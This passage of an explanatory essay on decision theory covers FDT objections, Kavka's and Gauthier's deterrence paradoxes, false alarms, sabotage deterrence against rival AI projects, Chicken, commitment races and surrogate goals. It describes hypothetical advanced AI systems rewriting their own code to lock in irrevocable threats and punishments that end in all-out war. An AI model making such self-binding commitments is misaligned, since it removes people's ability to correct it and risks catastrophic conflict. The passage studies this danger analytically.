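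A defender of FDT can reply that the two methods always agree about people as they actually are, but would disagree about someone who changed how she reasons and kept her genes. An FDT agent considers that change when she deliberates. For the methods to agree even then, the gene would have to change along with her reasoning, which would make it very unusual.

This reply still has an odd result. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that both predictors send a signal and that whichever arrives first determines what goes into the box. The agent knows the signals agree, so their order doesn't affect how much money is in the box, yet FDT's recommendation depends on that order.

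### When do two processes run the same algorithm?

Even with a simulation, FDT needs there to be a fact about whether the predictor ran the agent's algorithm. MacAskill argues that there isn't one. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign where we would expect no sign and omits the minus sign where we would expect one. For 2 + 2, the foreign calculator shows –4.

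If the minus sign has its usual meaning in the foreign country, the second calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret their displays. By the same reasoning, an agent could interpret the predictor's simulation as running her algorithm or a different one. FDT would recommend one-boxing under the first interpretation and two-boxing under the second.

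Most philosophical accounts of when a physical process carries out a computation allow one process to carry out very many computations at once. MacAskill points out that some part of the US economy might then happen to match the agent's algorithm. If the agent imagined her algorithm giving a different output, she would have to imagine a different economy too.

Most predictors won't have an exact copy of the agent's algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing the output of his algorithm would change the output of his brother's, and he sees no way to answer without looking at how often the two agree. But FDT can't rely on that kind of correlation, because doing so would make the gene relevant again.

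It is also unclear, as noted earlier, how to imagine a mathematical function with an output it doesn't have. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists five ways to understand the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. For example, addition might work normally except for this pair of numbers, or "1048" might refer to some other number. Each interpretation would change different things elsewhere. Schwarz adds that in ordinary mathematical reasoning, anything follows from a false mathematical assumption. If FDT recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing would let us conclude both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million.

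He also asks why the agent couldn't suppose that she is the kind of agent who two-boxes, since some possible agents do. This would avoid the impossible supposition, but she would still have to work out which other facts would be different if she were that kind of agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding these dependencies may be the largest open problem for FDT. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible, and that people can often tell when someone is predicting them. Demski thinks other theories share the difficulty. CDT has to start from a description of what causes what, and anyone who thinks that suffering depends on which computations a brain performs also needs to know when two systems perform the same one. He grants, however, that it is still worse for a theory to leave more indeterminate.

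### Arbitrary jumps

MacAskill also objects that FDT must draw a sharp line between correlation and prediction. Suppose a physical process inclines people to one-box and also puts money in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose someone looks at the process, sees that it will lead the agent to one-box, and fills the box for that reason. This person is making a prediction, so FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. But the person might barely understand what they are doing, and we can imagine a series of cases in which their understanding improves by tiny steps. Somewhere in the series FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small difference could change the right choice.

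Demski and other commenters on the critique reply that under any rule for choosing the best option, a slight difference can sometimes change which option is chosen. If the price of one hotel rises a penny at a time, a traveller will eventually switch to another. The two hotels are about equally good at that point, so the choice hardly matters. But if the forecast's dependence on the agent's procedure is all-or-nothing, a tiny change in the predictor could alter the value of one-boxing by almost a million dollars.

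The jump is harmless if the agent is unsure whether the forecast depends on her procedure. Let m be her probability that it does, in Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. If it does, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, a difference of $979,000. If it doesn't, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. One-boxing is therefore better when

979,000m > 1,000 × (1 − m),

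which means m is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. At exactly that value, the two options are worth the same, as with the hotels. But MacAskill could reply that his agent may know every physical detail of the predictor. She would then have nothing left to be unsure about except whether the process counts as running her algorithm, and he thinks there is no fact about that.

### Armstrong's pragmatic version

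In July 2026, Stuart Armstrong proposed a version of FDT that doesn't need a definition of "the same algorithm". In what he calls pragmatic FDT, or p-FDT, the agent looks for processes that match her own decision-making up to a relabelling. More exactly, processes f and g are isomorphic if there is a reversible translation φ of inputs and outputs such that

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input x that the translation covers. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and reverses the sign of the outputs. The calculators are isomorphic whatever the minus sign means abroad, and Armstrong thinks that is all the agent needs to know.

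The agent then decides in four steps:

1. **Baseline.** She works out which act CDT recommends and its expected utility.
2. **Search.** She looks for parts of the world that are probably isomorphic to her own decision process.
3. **Evaluate.** For each candidate, she finds the policy that would be best if her choice also set the output of the matching process. She weights this by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes that the world ignores her policy.
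4. **Adopt or default.** If the best such policy beats the baseline, she adopts it. If none does, she follows CDT.

The third step gives the agent an m like the one in Newcomb's problem above. The search excludes the gene, because no experiment would show it changing with her decision. It also excludes the US economy, because nobody has found a match she could use.

Armstrong accepts that p-FDT switches its recommendation as the predictor changes, and says it can switch more than once. The agent two-boxes if the predictor relies on her nationality, and usually if the predictor is a person with good instincts. She one-boxes if the predictor simulates her. But if she is clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she one-boxes there and two-boxes in reality. In his view, each switch happens where a useful match appears or changes.

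We can test p-FDT on a blackmailer who demands $100,000 from a victim who will otherwise lose $1,000,000. Before any demand arrives, the victim thinks it 95% likely that he uses a perfect model of her decision process and threatens only people who would pay, and 5% likely that he threatens everyone.

CDT recommends paying once the demand arrives. Both kinds of blackmailer would threaten someone who pays, so the baseline cost is $100,000. Her search finds the blackmailer's model, with a probability m of 95% that the match is real. A policy of refusing costs nothing if the match is real and $1,000,000 if it isn't. Its expected cost is 0.05 × 1,000,000 = $50,000, which is less than the baseline, so she adopts it. This is the refusal condition with r = 1 − m and s = 1. For a $1 demand, she would need m to be above 99.9999%, so at 95% she would default to paying.

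Now suppose the demand arrives. A blackmailer with a faultless model of a refuser wouldn't have sent it. If the recipient updates on this, m falls from 95% to zero and p-FDT recommends paying. But a blackmailer with a faultless model would have predicted that too, and so would always have sent her the demand. Armstrong doesn't specify in his four steps whether m is her probability before or after the demand arrives. He expects an agent whose policy is to refuse demands to take Left even when the bomb is real, so he presumably means the probability before. In that case, p-FDT requires her to act on her prior in just the way MacAskill rejects.

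Armstrong also says that an agent ignores the match and falls back on CDT when others try to extort her through her reasoning about predictions. That would work in XOR Blackmail, where CDT refuses to pay, but in Mechanical Blackmail CDT pays.

The agent also has to judge for herself how much evidence makes a match "likely true". Armstrong suggests running the same inputs through both processes and trying to make them disagree, or using randomised trials to check whether a predictor is tracking people's decisions or only a gene. He admits that the search can be arbitrarily hard and that an agent may miss a match that exists, so two agents facing the same blackmailer could reasonably choose differently. A match on a single decision is also weak evidence, because "pay" and "refuse" are only two outputs and she could map them onto the two positions of any light switch.

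## Should a country retaliate once deterrence has failed?

In nuclear deterrence, unlike in blackmail, the hard choice falls on the party that made the threat. If a government has promised to answer any nuclear attack in kind and is attacked anyway, retaliating would kill millions of people and save nobody.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) imagines a superpower called nation N. N's leaders are confident that threatening nuclear retaliation will deter their rival, but only if they mean it, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. They also recognise that if the rival obliterated N in a surprise attack, they would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Retaliation would punish the leaders who ordered the attack and stop them from dominating the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent civilians and might add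 enough fallout to destroy the human race.

### What the intention is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why N's leaders might want to intend something so terrible. Suppose they count harm to everyone, including the rival's civilians. An attack on N would do 100 units of harm, and retaliation would do another 100. The probability of an attack is 10% if N does not intend to retaliate and 1% if it sincerely does.

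- Without the intention, the expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10.
- With the intention, the expected loss is 0.01 × (100 + 100) = 2.

Forming the intention therefore saves 8. But once an attack has happened, N has already lost the first 100, and retaliating only adds 100 more, so CDT and EDT recommend holding back. UDT recommends retaliating, provided the rival's decision depended on N's policy, as it would if spies could report what N's leaders would do. N's leaders are in much the same position as the agent who sees the bomb, except that most of the people who would die had no part in choosing the policy.

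The intention can be worth forming even if retaliation would do far more harm than the attack. If retaliation does R units of harm, the intention lowers expected harm as long as 0.01 × (100 + R) is less than 10, or R is below 900. By this reasoning, N's leaders could justify intending to do almost nine times as much harm as they had suffered. But if retaliation might end the human race, R could easily be above 900, and the intention would raise expected harm even though it made an attack ten times less likely.

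### Can it be right to intend a wrong act?

Kavka calls N's position a special deterrent situation. In such a situation, the defender probably has to intend retaliation to prevent a terrible and unjust harm, and the intention would very probably prevent it. That harm and the harm retaliation would cause are both very large, and the second is roughly similar in size to the first or smaller. The defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if deterrence failed.

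He then assumes that when a great deal of harm is at stake, people should do whatever has the highest expected utility. To make this acceptable to non-utilitarians, he applies it only where the alternative would probably lead to serious injustice. He also requires that the useful act carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, so that even someone who thinks it always wrong to kill the innocent could agree. It follows that N's leaders would be right to form an intention they would be wrong to act on.

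This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. He finds the principle, at least implicitly, in Aquinas, Kant and Bentham, and it seems to cover conditional intentions too. Someone who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult is about as bad as a killer, even if the neighbour never insults him again.

Kavka thinks the principle works for ordinary intentions because they usually affect the world only through the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also affects the rival directly, and if it succeeds, the act never takes place. N's leaders can want to have the intention without wanting to retaliate. The philosopher Anthony Kenny had used the principle to condemn nuclear deterrence, and Kavka replies that Kenny applied it to the kind of case where it is most doubtful.

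But Kavka doesn't think that N's leaders can form the intention to retaliate simply by deciding to. If they are good, they let conclusive moral reasons against retaliating settle what they do. If they are also rational, they don't intend to do what they believe they will have conclusive reasons not to do. His second paradox is that there are right things that only someone less rational or less good could do.

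### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) raises the same difficulty without any killing. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. It would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten the next morning. You are then free to change your mind and not drink the toxin.

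You would accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can't get round this by planning to change your mind later, because then you don't intend to drink. The contract also rules out outside help, such as hiring a hypnotist or paying a hitman to kill you if you don't drink. Nor is drinking good evidence that you have won, because either nobody has received the offer before or past winners drank less often than past losers.

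Kavka concludes that you can't form the intention to drink the toxin, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He regards an intention as a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act itself. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason to actually drink. Wanting to have an intention isn't enough to produce one, just as wanting to believe something isn't enough to make you believe it.

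This argument depends on what counts as a reason for drinking. A follower of UDT compares a policy of drinking, which brings a million dollars and a day's illness, with a policy of not drinking, which brings neither. If the scanner in effect detects which policy she will follow, she has a reason to drink and so can sincerely intend to. For Kavka, reasons for an act have to come from features of the act or its possible consequences, and by the afternoon nothing she does can affect whether she gets the million.

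If Kavka is right about N's leaders, they can form the intention to retaliate only by changing their own characters. They might try some form of re-education to become vengeful enough to mean the threat. Kavka's third paradox is that it could be right for good people to try to corrupt themselves in this way. Bluffing would be easier, but he points out that they could attempt the change while also bluffing, in case the attempt fails. In his variation on the paradox, the leaders are already vengeful, and it would be wrong for them to reform.

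### Does a rational intention make the act rational?

The philosopher David Gauthier denied that it can be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. His 1984 paper *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* argued that retaliation can be rational when it follows from a rational policy of deterrence. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) summarises the main step: an intention is rational if having it maximises expected utility, and a rational intention makes the intended act rational. In the example, intending to retaliate cuts the expected loss from 10 to 2, so on this view the intention is rational, and so is retaliating if the attack comes, even though it does another 100 units of harm.

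In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) uses a story adapted from Hume to explain why he judges acts this way. My crops will be ready next week and yours a week later. We would each do better by harvesting together than alone, but you will help me only if you expect me to help you afterwards. I am about to retire to Florida, so my reputation here no longer matters. If at each moment I do what is best for me from then on, I won't return your help. You know this, so you don't help me, and we each harvest alone.

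Gauthier thinks that a method of deliberation that leads to this result gives a mistaken account of a person's reasons. He proposes to judge such methods by how well people's lives go when they use them, counting the effects of both the acts a method recommends and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. On his view, an act is rational if the best method leads to it, even when another act would be better from then on.

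Gauthier therefore thinks you should drink the toxin. Suppose you could prove your intention to the billionaire by having someone tie you to a couch overnight, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth. For a million dollars, you would presumably agree. Gauthier argues that it must then be even better to decide to drink and spend the night in bed. Yudkowsky and Soares later made the same complaint about agents who pay to bind themselves.

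Critics objected to the calculation as well as the principle. Brams and Kilgour thought it sensible only if prior commitments guarantee that the retaliator will carry out the threat. Without that guarantee, a rival who doubts that N would retaliate has little reason to be deterred, and the probability of attack might stay near 10%. Gauthier can answer that a leader who accepts his theory needs no further guarantee, but the rival must believe that she accepts it and will still accept it after her country is in ruins.

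Gauthier asks about rationality, and an intention could be rational without being moral. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein (1999) defends a more limited moral conclusion. She thinks it is sometimes permissible to threaten a harm that it would be wrong to inflict, and that inflicting it may become permissible once the threat has failed.

### Lewis and Parfit

In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), David Lewis sides with Kavka against Gauthier, who had argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy of deterrence and reject the acts it requires. Lewis replies that forming the intention to retaliate and later retaliating are two different acts, and he sees nothing inconsistent in calling the first right and the second wrong. MacAskill's global CDT later separated dispositions from acts in the same way.

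Lewis considers a reply on Gauthier's behalf. To give yourself the intention to retaliate, you would have to give yourself a desire that would move you to carry it out. Retaliating would then be rational because it would satisfy that desire. Lewis accepts that it would be rational only in a minimal sense. The new desire might conflict with everything else you care about, and acting on it would still fail to serve your desires taken as a whole.

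Lewis also asks what we should think of the officers who would launch the missiles, if deterrence depended on their intention to retaliate. They would have protected their country in the best way available, and they would be ready to commit a massacre for nothing. Lewis thinks we can say both things about them. He sees no need for a single overall verdict on a person, and would leave that to God at the Last Judgement, if there is one.

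Gauthier names Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* appeared in the same year, as a possible source of another objection, though he doesn't examine how closely it matches what Parfit wrote. The objection is that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. If you would do better by believing that it is rational to keep assurances and carry out threats, you have good reason to acquire that belief. But the belief is false, and carrying out the threat is irrational when the time comes. For N's leaders, this would mean that they should persuade themselves, if they can, that retaliation makes sense, even though an impartial observer could see that it doesn't.

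Gauthier answers that such a theory of rationality defeats itself. An agent who accepts it aims to make her life go as well as possible, but must then abandon the theory to achieve that aim. He admits that this isn't a formal contradiction, but thinks it perverse to accept a self-defeating theory when another is available. Parfit's side can reply that a useful belief needn't be true, as we accept about other subjects. For example, a patient may recover faster if she overestimates her chances, even though her estimate is wrong.

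### Gauthier changes his mind

By 1994, Gauthier himself thought that his defence of deterrence failed. He had argued that an agent should carry out a threat if it had been reasonable to make it. But when a threat fails, the agent learns that making it has left her worse off. Carrying it out would ignore that knowledge and make things even worse.

He therefore adopted a stricter test. An agent should carry out a commitment only if she expects to end up better off than if she had never made it. You should still drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither. You should also return your neighbour's help, because harvesting together is better than harvesting alone. But N's leaders should not retaliate, because the total harm would be 200, and without the threat it would have been at most 100. Since they know in advance that they won't retaliate, they can't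 sincerely threaten to.

In the earlier cases, this test separates sacrifices that come with a reward from those that bring nothing. The hitchhiker should pay her driver, because without her readiness to pay she would be dead. Someone who finds both of Newcomb's transparent boxes full should leave the $1,000, because her willingness to leave it made her a millionaire. In Bomb, however, the agent should take Right, because burning to death is much worse than the $100 she would have lost if she had never been disposed to take Left.

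The new test that frees N's leaders from having to retaliate can also prevent a good bargain, as Gauthier illustrates with a riskier harvest. There is an 80% chance that working together will be worth 8 to me and a 20% chance that it will be worth 0, while working alone is worth 5. An assurance that I always kept would be worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to me. But if I am unlucky, keeping it leaves me with 0 instead of 5, so under the new test I should break it. My neighbour can foresee this. She gets 10 if I return her help, 0 if I don't, and 9 if we both work alone, so my conditional assurance is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her and she refuses.

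Gauthier tries to recover some of these gains by considering general policies. For example, a firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. If the policy has saved the firm 50 by deterring other price cuts, and one failed threat costs it 30 to carry out, it is still 20 better off than it would have been without the policy, so it should retaliate. This reasoning makes sense for threats that an agent repeats many times and loses little by carrying out, but it offers little support for all-out nuclear retaliation, which N could carry out only once. A defender of the argument could count the years of peace that the threat had already brought, but those years would have to outweigh the deaths on both sides.

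### False alarms

In the cases so far, N has retaliated only against real attacks, but a warning of an attack can be false. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) mentions hints from Khrushchev and his colleagues that a radar operator could mistake seagulls or meteors for aircraft or missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, did not report an attack, and he later said, "They were lucky it was me on shift that night." Weiner, in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, thinks that another officer would probably have reported an attack and started a nuclear war.

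Let f be the probability that N retaliates by mistake if no attack comes, over the same period as the other probabilities. The rival then strikes back, so the total harm is again 200. The policy of retaliating now has an expected loss of

0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × f × 200 = 2 + 198f.

This is less than 10, the expected loss without the policy, only if f is below about 4%. Over a ten-year period, that limits the yearly risk to about 0.4%. The table shows how the limit changes when deterrence is less effective or an attack was unlikely to begin with.

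| Chance of attack without the policy | Chance of attack with it | The policy stops paying when f reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 4% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The last row matters most for a country whose rival probably wouldn't attack anyway. The threat still makes an attack ten times less likely, but it prevents so little expected harm that a small risk of error cancels the benefit.

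Successful deterrence also makes each alarm less likely to be real. Suppose f is 2%, and the warning system always detects a real attack. With the policy in place, the chance of a real attack is 1% and the chance of a false alarm is 0.99 × 2%, or about 2%, so about two in three alarms are false. Without deterrence, about 85% of alarms from the same system would be real. N's expected loss under the policy is still only about 6, so under UDT, its leaders should launch on an alarm that is probably false if the only alternative policy is never to retaliate.

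Nobody knows the true values of these probabilities. Weiner argues that luck may have played a large part in keeping the peace between the superpowers, which deterrence theorists often credit to the threat of retaliation. Kennedy and his advisers didn't realise that nuclear weapons in Cuba were already functional. Two hydrogen bombs accidentally fell over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and Weiner says they probably should have gone off. If luck explains much of the peace, the usual account overstates how much threats reduce the risk of attack and understates f.

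### Ways round the paradox

N's leaders might avoid the problem by waiting until they have confirmed an attack. Waiting would prevent most mistakes, but a rival who hoped to destroy N's missiles or kill its leaders before N could retaliate would have less to fear. Suppose that waiting cuts f from 5% to 0.1% and raises the chance of attack from 1% to 2%. The table compares waiting with three other policies.

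| Policy | Chance of attack | Chance of a mistaken war if no attack comes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retaliate, and let the rival know | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| Retaliate as soon as the alarm sounds | 1% | 5% | 11.9 |
| Retaliate only after confirming an attack | 2% | 0.1% | 4.2 |
| Bluff, with a 20% chance that the rival finds out | 2.8% | 0 | 2.8 |

With these numbers, retaliating at the first alarm is worse than having no deterrent. Waiting is much better, but N's leaders must still intend to retaliate after a confirmed attack, so Kavka's paradox remains. Bluffing removes the paradox because the leaders don't intend to retaliate, and a bluff can't start a war by mistake. Bluffing is better than waiting if the chance of exposure is below about 36%. Kavka thinks bluffing will usually be promising, so he expects few real cases to meet his conditions. But as Lewis says, recommending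 a bluff doesn't solve the paradox, which by definition arises only in cases where a bluff would fail.

Lewis responds that a commander would never know that retaliation was useless. After a large attack, the commander would know that there had been many explosions, but not how much of the country was left or how many missiles the enemy still had. A counterattack might destroy those missiles or stop the war, but it might also provoke another strike. Lewis thinks that launching could well be the best gamble, and that officers should intend to launch only if it is.

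On this view, intention and act are right or wrong together. How often they would be right depends on facts that Lewis says nobody can know. If a counterattack would do 100 units of harm and might prevent another 300, it would be justified only if its chance of success were more than one in three. Kavka and Kenny objected that a threat of useless, all-out revenge would still lie behind any limited threat. Lewis answered that even a counterattack aimed only at missiles would do dreadful damage, so an enemy would have plenty to fear without the threat of revenge. If he is right, N's leaders don't need the intention that causes the paradox.

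Automatic retaliation, one of the commitment devices on Slantchev's list, leaves the decision to a machine. Once the machine is running and nobody can stop it, no one has to carry out a useless massacre, just as the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail never has to decide whether to publish. But someone has to decide to build it, knowing what it may do. If its sensors are no better than those in the table's second row, its expected loss is also 11.9, and no one in Petrov's position is there to doubt the alarm. A switch would let a person prevent mistakes, but that person would again have to choose whether to allow useless retaliation.

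A threat can also leave something to chance. In a passage that Weiner quotes from *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes threats where "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control." Suppose a rival demands a concession from N. N would lose 20 by conceding, and each side would lose 100 in a war, so N can't credibly threaten to start one. But suppose standing firm would start a crisis that has a 10% chance of becoming a war and otherwise ends with the rival giving up. N would then lose 10 on average by standing firm, which is less than it would lose by conceding, so it will stand firm. The rival foresees this and expects to lose 10 by making the demand.

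N's leaders can sincerely make this threat because they would want to carry it out. It works here as long as the risk of war is below 20%. They have to accept a real chance of a massacre, but they never have to intend one. If rivals tested N in ten such crises, the chance of at least one war would be about 65%. This kind of threat suits disputes over less than survival. After an all-out attack, N has nothing left to gain by running a risk.

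### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. They expect states to fear that a rival will gain lasting dominance by building AI far more capable than any human. A state that tries this should expect others to sabotage its project, for example with cyberattacks on its AI training or, if necessary, physical attacks on its data centres.

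Sabotage is supposed to prevent the harm, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after the harm and can't undo it. Suppose a state would lose 100 units of value if a rival's project succeeded, and 5 if it sabotaged the project. If deterrence fails and the rival goes ahead, the state still prefers sabotage, so its leaders can intend it without corrupting themselves or binding themselves in advance. Threatening sabotage is closer to a warning than to a threat of mutual destruction, since carrying it out leaves the state better off than doing nothing.

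The difference shrinks if the rival might respond to sabotage with war. If war means a loss of 200 for the state that carries out the sabotage, sabotage is better only while the chance of war is below about 47%. Above that, the state would prefer to let the project continue, so its threat of sabotage would again need something to make it credible.

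## What happens when both sides have committed not to yield?

A policy of refusing deters only threateners who take it into account. If a blackmailer commits to threatening everyone, whether or not they would pay, refusers receive the demand as often as payers, and even UDT recommends yielding.

A threatener gains by ignoring his victim's policy if she studies his before choosing her own. The same holds for the victim if he studies hers first. Each side therefore wants to be stubborn so that the other has to adapt. If both are stubborn, he makes the threat, she refuses, and both are ruined.

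### Chicken

Game theorists model this kind of contest as the game of Chicken. Two drivers head for each other, and each can hold out by driving on or yield by swerving. If only one yields, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both yield, each gets 0. If both hold out, they collide and each gets −D, where D is greater than 1.

| | B holds out | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A holds out | −D, −D | 1, −1 |
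| A yields | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver's best reply is to yield if the other holds out and to hold out if the other yields. The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither driver chooses at random, one for each possible winner, and nothing in the game favours either equilibrium.

A third equilibrium involves chance. Suppose that B holds out with probability h. Then for A,

EU(hold out) = (1 − h) × 1 + h × (−D)

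EU(yield) = (1 − h) × 0 + h × (−1) = −h.

A is willing to leave the choice to chance only if these are equal, which requires 1 − h − hD = −h, or h = 1/D. The same reasoning applies to B. With D = 10, each driver holds out 10% of the time. They collide in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of plays, one of them wins in 18%, and both swerve in 81%. Each expects −0.1. (Slantchev's crisis game, where each side escalated with probability one fifth, is Chicken with D = 5.)

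In this equilibrium, the game becomes safer as the collision gets worse. Collisions happen with probability 1/D², so each driver's average loss from them is D × 1/D² = 1/D, which falls as D rises. But the equilibrium assumes that each driver knows how likely the other is to hold out. Suppose each is 95% confident that the other will yield. With D = 10, holding out is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, and yielding is worth −0.05. Both drivers therefore hold out and are certain to collide, because each has calculated correctly from a wrong belief about the other.

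### Commitment races

A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins if the other driver can still steer. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes a race in which each side hurries to commit first so that the other must adapt. He is worried about agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how they came to face their options. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Concern for reputation usually restrains them. Even a purely calculating child won't hand over his lunch money if that will bring more bullying. But this restraint fails when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little.

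An agent's position in the race depends on how much each agent had learned about the other when it committed, not on which acted first. If A can predict that B will commit, A is in the position of the second driver, even if B hasn't acted yet. An agent therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much about its rivals, although more thought would lead to better commitments. Kokotajlo adds that adopting an updateless theory is like making a great many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad that he could not bind himself to it.

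His main example is of two advanced AI systems that each modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

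Suppose A and B are dividing a resource and get nothing if they fight. A's utility equals its share x, while B's is the square root of its share, √(1 − x). The Nash solution maximises x√(1 − x), which gives A two thirds. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets x = √(1 − x), which gives A about 61.8%. If A has committed to fight for the Nash share, and B has committed to fight if A demands more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky share, they go to war over about 5% of the resource.

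### How correct reasoning leads to a collision

UDT can lead two agents into the same trap. Suppose that in Chicken with D = 10, A thinks it 95% likely that B will find out A's policy and adapt to it, and 5% likely that B has already committed to holding out. A compares two policies:

- **Hold out whatever B does.** An adaptable B yields and a committed B collides with A, so this is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45.
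- **Yield if B has committed.** An adaptable B sees this and commits, so A has to yield to either kind of opponent. This is worth −1.

Holding out is a much better policy than yielding under A's prior. If B has the same beliefs about A, B also chooses to hold out. When they meet, each sees that the other has committed, but UDT still recommends holding out, because that was the best policy before either knew anything about the other. As in Bomb, each agent accepts a disaster it foresees. But the agent in Bomb is unlucky only once in 10²⁴ cases, whereas these two collide every time they meet, because each has a mistaken prior about the other.

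CDT is safer here only if the agents cannot commit. Two CDT agents who could still steer would each have reason to swerve if they saw the other keep driving straight. But a CDT agent with A's beliefs would throw out the steering wheel beforehand if it could.

Two exact copies that follow FDT can avoid the problem if they know they are copies. Whatever one does, the other does too, so they compare a collision, worth −10, with mutual yielding, worth 0, and both yield. The danger is greatest between agents who reason differently or can't tell how similar they are.

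### Replies to Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee the war and make better commitments, and replies that the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that costly fights are rare among people today. But people can seldom bind themselves for life, while an AI system might do so by changing its own code, and it might also be harder to retaliate against. Kokotajlo gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but who fortunately couldn't commit to doing it.

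He says less about the objection that any system foolish enough to rush into such commitments would be too foolish to do much harm. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. In the original post he wasn't certain that commitment races were a big problem, but in September 2020 he added that they were among the most important things to think about.

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) offered a more optimistic reply. It first argued that an agent can easily resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the weaker claim that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from escalating to disaster. Committing before simulating a rival protects an agent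 from having to adapt to it, but two agents who both do this can still make incompatible demands.

Some defenders of FDT suggest giving in to threats just rarely enough that threateners don't gain by making them. In the small threat game, a victim who yields 90% of the time still refuses often enough to deter the threatener. If he has committed to the threat anyway, her expected loss is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19, rather than the 100 she would lose by always refusing. But a threatener may have committed himself when he expected a more compliant victim, and one such encounter in ten would still end in ruin for both.

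### Surrogate goals

Threats will sometimes fail, and other proposals aim to make those failures harmless. One is to give an agent a surrogate goal, something harmless for it to care about, so that threats target that goal instead of what really matters. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group in London, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

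In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money by threatening to kill her. She changes her values so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob then threatens to make the sphere instead. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give the less exotic example of an agent that cares about preventing money from being burned.

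Suppose Alice and Bob play the small threat game, where being killed is now worth −100 to Alice, and she refuses 5% of threats of either kind. If Bob threatens her life, she loses 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5 on average. If he threatens to make the sphere, she loses only 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 by her original values, because when she refuses, he makes a sphere instead of killing her. She still gives in as often as before, and Baumann stresses that surrogate goals do not prevent extortion itself.

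Bob has to find the new threat at least as attractive as the old one. In the small threat game, he loses 100 if he carries out a threat, so threatening is worthwhile if the chance of refusal is below about 9%. If he would lose 200 by making the sphere, the limit falls to about 5%, and he would rather threaten Alice's life. If he would lose only 50, the limit rises to about 17%, and she will attract more extortion. Baumann therefore wants surrogate goals to be as close as possible to "threatener-neutral", making threats neither more nor less attractive. He also warns that if a change hurts threateners, they might punish Alice for making it by targeting her original goals.

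Neutrality is hard to achieve when Alice doesn't know Bob's costs. Baumann (2019) models this problem mathematically in *Surrogate goals and private information*. Suppose killing her would cost any threatener 100, but making the sphere would cost some threateners 50 and others 150. The second group will keep threatening her life. She could redirect their threats to a surrogate that costs everyone 50 less to attack than the sphere, but then the first group could carry out their threats at no cost.

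Bob must also believe that Alice's values have changed. If he thinks the change is a ruse, he will threaten her life as before, so she is no worse off than without the surrogate goal. But once she really dreads the sphere, she has a reason to keep that secret, so Baumann thinks it is easier for her to announce the change before making it. An AI system could have the surrogate goal from the start, and a threatener might be able to verify it by simulating the system.

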